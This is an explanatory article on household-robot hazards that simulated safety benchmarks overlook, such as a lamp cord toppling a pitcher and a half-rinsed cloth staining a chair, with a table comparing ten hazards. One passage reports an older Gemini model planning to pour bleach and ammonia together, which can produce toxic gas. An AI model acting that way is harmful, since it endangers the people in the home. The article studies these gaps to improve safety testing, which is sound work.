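In one example, a robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot keeps its arm well away from the pitcher as it lifts the lamp, so a collision check on the arm would not detect a problem, but the cord tightens and the pitcher falls.

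In another example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and somebody interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, it has to wipe a light-coloured chair and could stain it with the leftover paint. The paint doesn't show because the cloth is folded, and the task record may list the cloth as "cleaned" because the robot started to clean it.

Both hazards can be written as constraints once somebody has thought of them. The cloth constraint, like the rule about contaminated tools, needs a record of earlier events. The cloth becomes "dirty" when it touches paint and "clean" again only after a check, and a dirty cloth must not touch the furniture.

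Some of these constraints also depend on hazards that a robot's sensors may miss. A hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, but handing it to a person could burn them. OmniGibson tracks temperature, but Tsai and colleagues point out that robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition that uses this simulator, receive only colour images, depth and their own joint positions. The simulator could label the handover correctly, but the robot often couldn't tell a hot glass from a cold one.

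The proposed tests change only the hidden factor. In the lamp test, the request and the positions of the objects stay the same, and only the route of the cord changes. In the cloth test, the final scene stays the same, but the robot has verified the cleaning in one version, been interrupted in another, and only recorded it as complete in a third. Testers can use washable paint and replaceable white fabric to measure how much paint reaches the chair. These matched versions would also make good training data, but nobody has yet published such a set.

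### Why hazard lists leave these out

A template usually starts with a task and a few objects needed for it. Farag and colleagues, for example, change the properties only of objects relevant to the task, such as the potato, pot, sink and stove for boiling a potato. A template built this way wouldn't make a pitcher dangerous when the task is to move a lamp, because the pitcher isn't relevant to that task.

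Checking every combination of objects quickly becomes impractical as scenes grow. A scene with 4 objects has 6 pairs and 4 groups of three, while one with 96 objects has 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three, nearly all of them harmless. The hazard with the lamp also depends on how the objects are connected, which "next to" doesn't specify. The phrase describes both a pitcher with a cord around its handle and a pitcher with a cord lying beside it.

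The synthetic sets miss hazards that build up over several tasks because most simulated runs begin with a reset, which gives the robot a clean cloth every time. Tsai and colleagues suggest also starting some tasks from the state the previous task left behind.

Language models probably miss different hazards, because they learn about household danger largely from text that people wrote for other people, such as warning labels and safety leaflets. Few leaflets explain that a lamp's cord can pull over a pitcher, since a person would usually feel the tug and stop. A robot arm without a force sensor might keep pulling. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require directly comparing the hazards that models list with real robot accidents.

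There is better evidence that models recognise a danger more readily than they account for it unprompted. In the tests by Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro identified 99.2% of unsafe actions when asked about them one at a time, but only 78.2% of its longer plans were both successful and safe. In the audit paper, an older Gemini model was given a generated picture of a dirty sink with bottles of ammonia and bleach beside it and told to use the available cleaners. It planned to pour from both, which can produce toxic gas.

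Human review can then remove the unusual hazards that a model does suggest. For IS-Bench, reviewers discarded safety principles that were too rare or too hard to simulate. That is sensible for a benchmark that has to run, but it removes hazards that people are unlikely to think of later.

Checking outcomes instead of written rules would catch some of these omissions. DamageSim tracks the health of every object, so it would register a broken pitcher even if no rule mentioned cords. Tsai and colleagues suggest searching for such cases automatically by changing a scene at random, keeping the versions that come closest to causing harm, and changing those again. But the search can find only what the simulator contains, so it would miss the falling pitcher if the lamp were modeled as a single rigid object without a cord.

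### Ten hazards compared

The table compares ten hazards. An entry of "No known case" is weak evidence that a hazard is rare, because few robots do these chores yet and nobody logs their accidents systematically.

| Hazard | Can a designer script it? | Can a simulator compute it? | Has a real robot caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water spills onto a laptop | Yes | The flow, yes; the damage depends on a guessed threshold | Robots have spilled water in a test and a demonstration, but not onto a laptop in use |
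| Crockery falls off a table | Yes | Yes, with a guessed breaking force | Yes, in a restaurant |
| A moving limb hits a child | Only if the simulator has children | The force, yes; the injury, only roughly | Yes, in a museum and a mall |
| The robot kicks someone while getting up | Yes, by making it fall near a person | The force, yes; the injury, only roughly | One case on video |
| A battery overheats or catches fire | Only as a rule about charging | Not in the simulators described here | Yes, ten reports for one company's pool cleaners |
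| Someone trips over a toy left on the stairs | Yes | Only with a simulated person who can trip | No known case |
| Bleach mixes with ammonia | Yes, using labels | The mixing, yes; the gas, no | No known case |
| Raw meat contaminates a salad | Yes, but not in AI2-THOR | The contact, yes; the bacteria, no | No known case |
| A lamp's cord pulls over a pitcher | Yes, once somebody thinks of it | Yes, with a flexible cord | No known case |
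| A half-rinsed cloth stains a chair | Yes, if the cloth's history carries over | Roughly | No known case |

A designer could script all ten hazards in some form, so most of the gaps don't come from technical limits on what a rule can express. The columns still match poorly. Injuries from moving limbs have some of the clearest real evidence, yet few of the generated sets include a person the robot could hit. Spills and breakages are easier to simulate and much more common in the synthetic data. For the chemical and food hazards, the real column is almost certain to be empty. As of February 2026, Rivière and Denain knew of no general-purpose robot that had made pasta or a salad.

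### Do the frequencies have to match?

An engineer could object that training examples don't need to match real accident rates to teach a constraint. A robot shouldn't carry a full cup over a laptop, whether spills happen once in a hundred runs or once in a million. If the training set covers every kind of harm, it shouldn't matter that it contains far too many spills and too few burns.

Generating unsafe examples in simulation works when the state determines whether an action is unsafe, the robot can sense that state, and the examples lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, on both sides. Learning a separate constraint for each kind of harm also helps. A single classifier trained on 10,000 spills and 10 burns could label every burn as safe and still get 99.9% of the unsafe examples right. Those errors would be obvious in the accuracy of a separate burn classifier, although ten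 examples would rarely be enough to train one.

How often each hazard appears in the training set matters when harm is uncertain. A robot needs realistic probabilities to decide whether a 1% risk of a spill justifies a detour, and an engineer needs them to set an alarm threshold. Reweighting the examples can correct their proportions, but only for hazards that the set includes.

Covering every kind of harm is also hard because the same harm can happen in different ways. A training set might contain thousands of examples in which a glass pitcher falls after the robot's arm bumps it. A robot can learn from these to keep its arm away from pitchers, but it would still drag one off the table by pulling a lamp cord that is caught on it. The examples need to cover each way a harm can happen, and nobody has a complete list of these for household robots.
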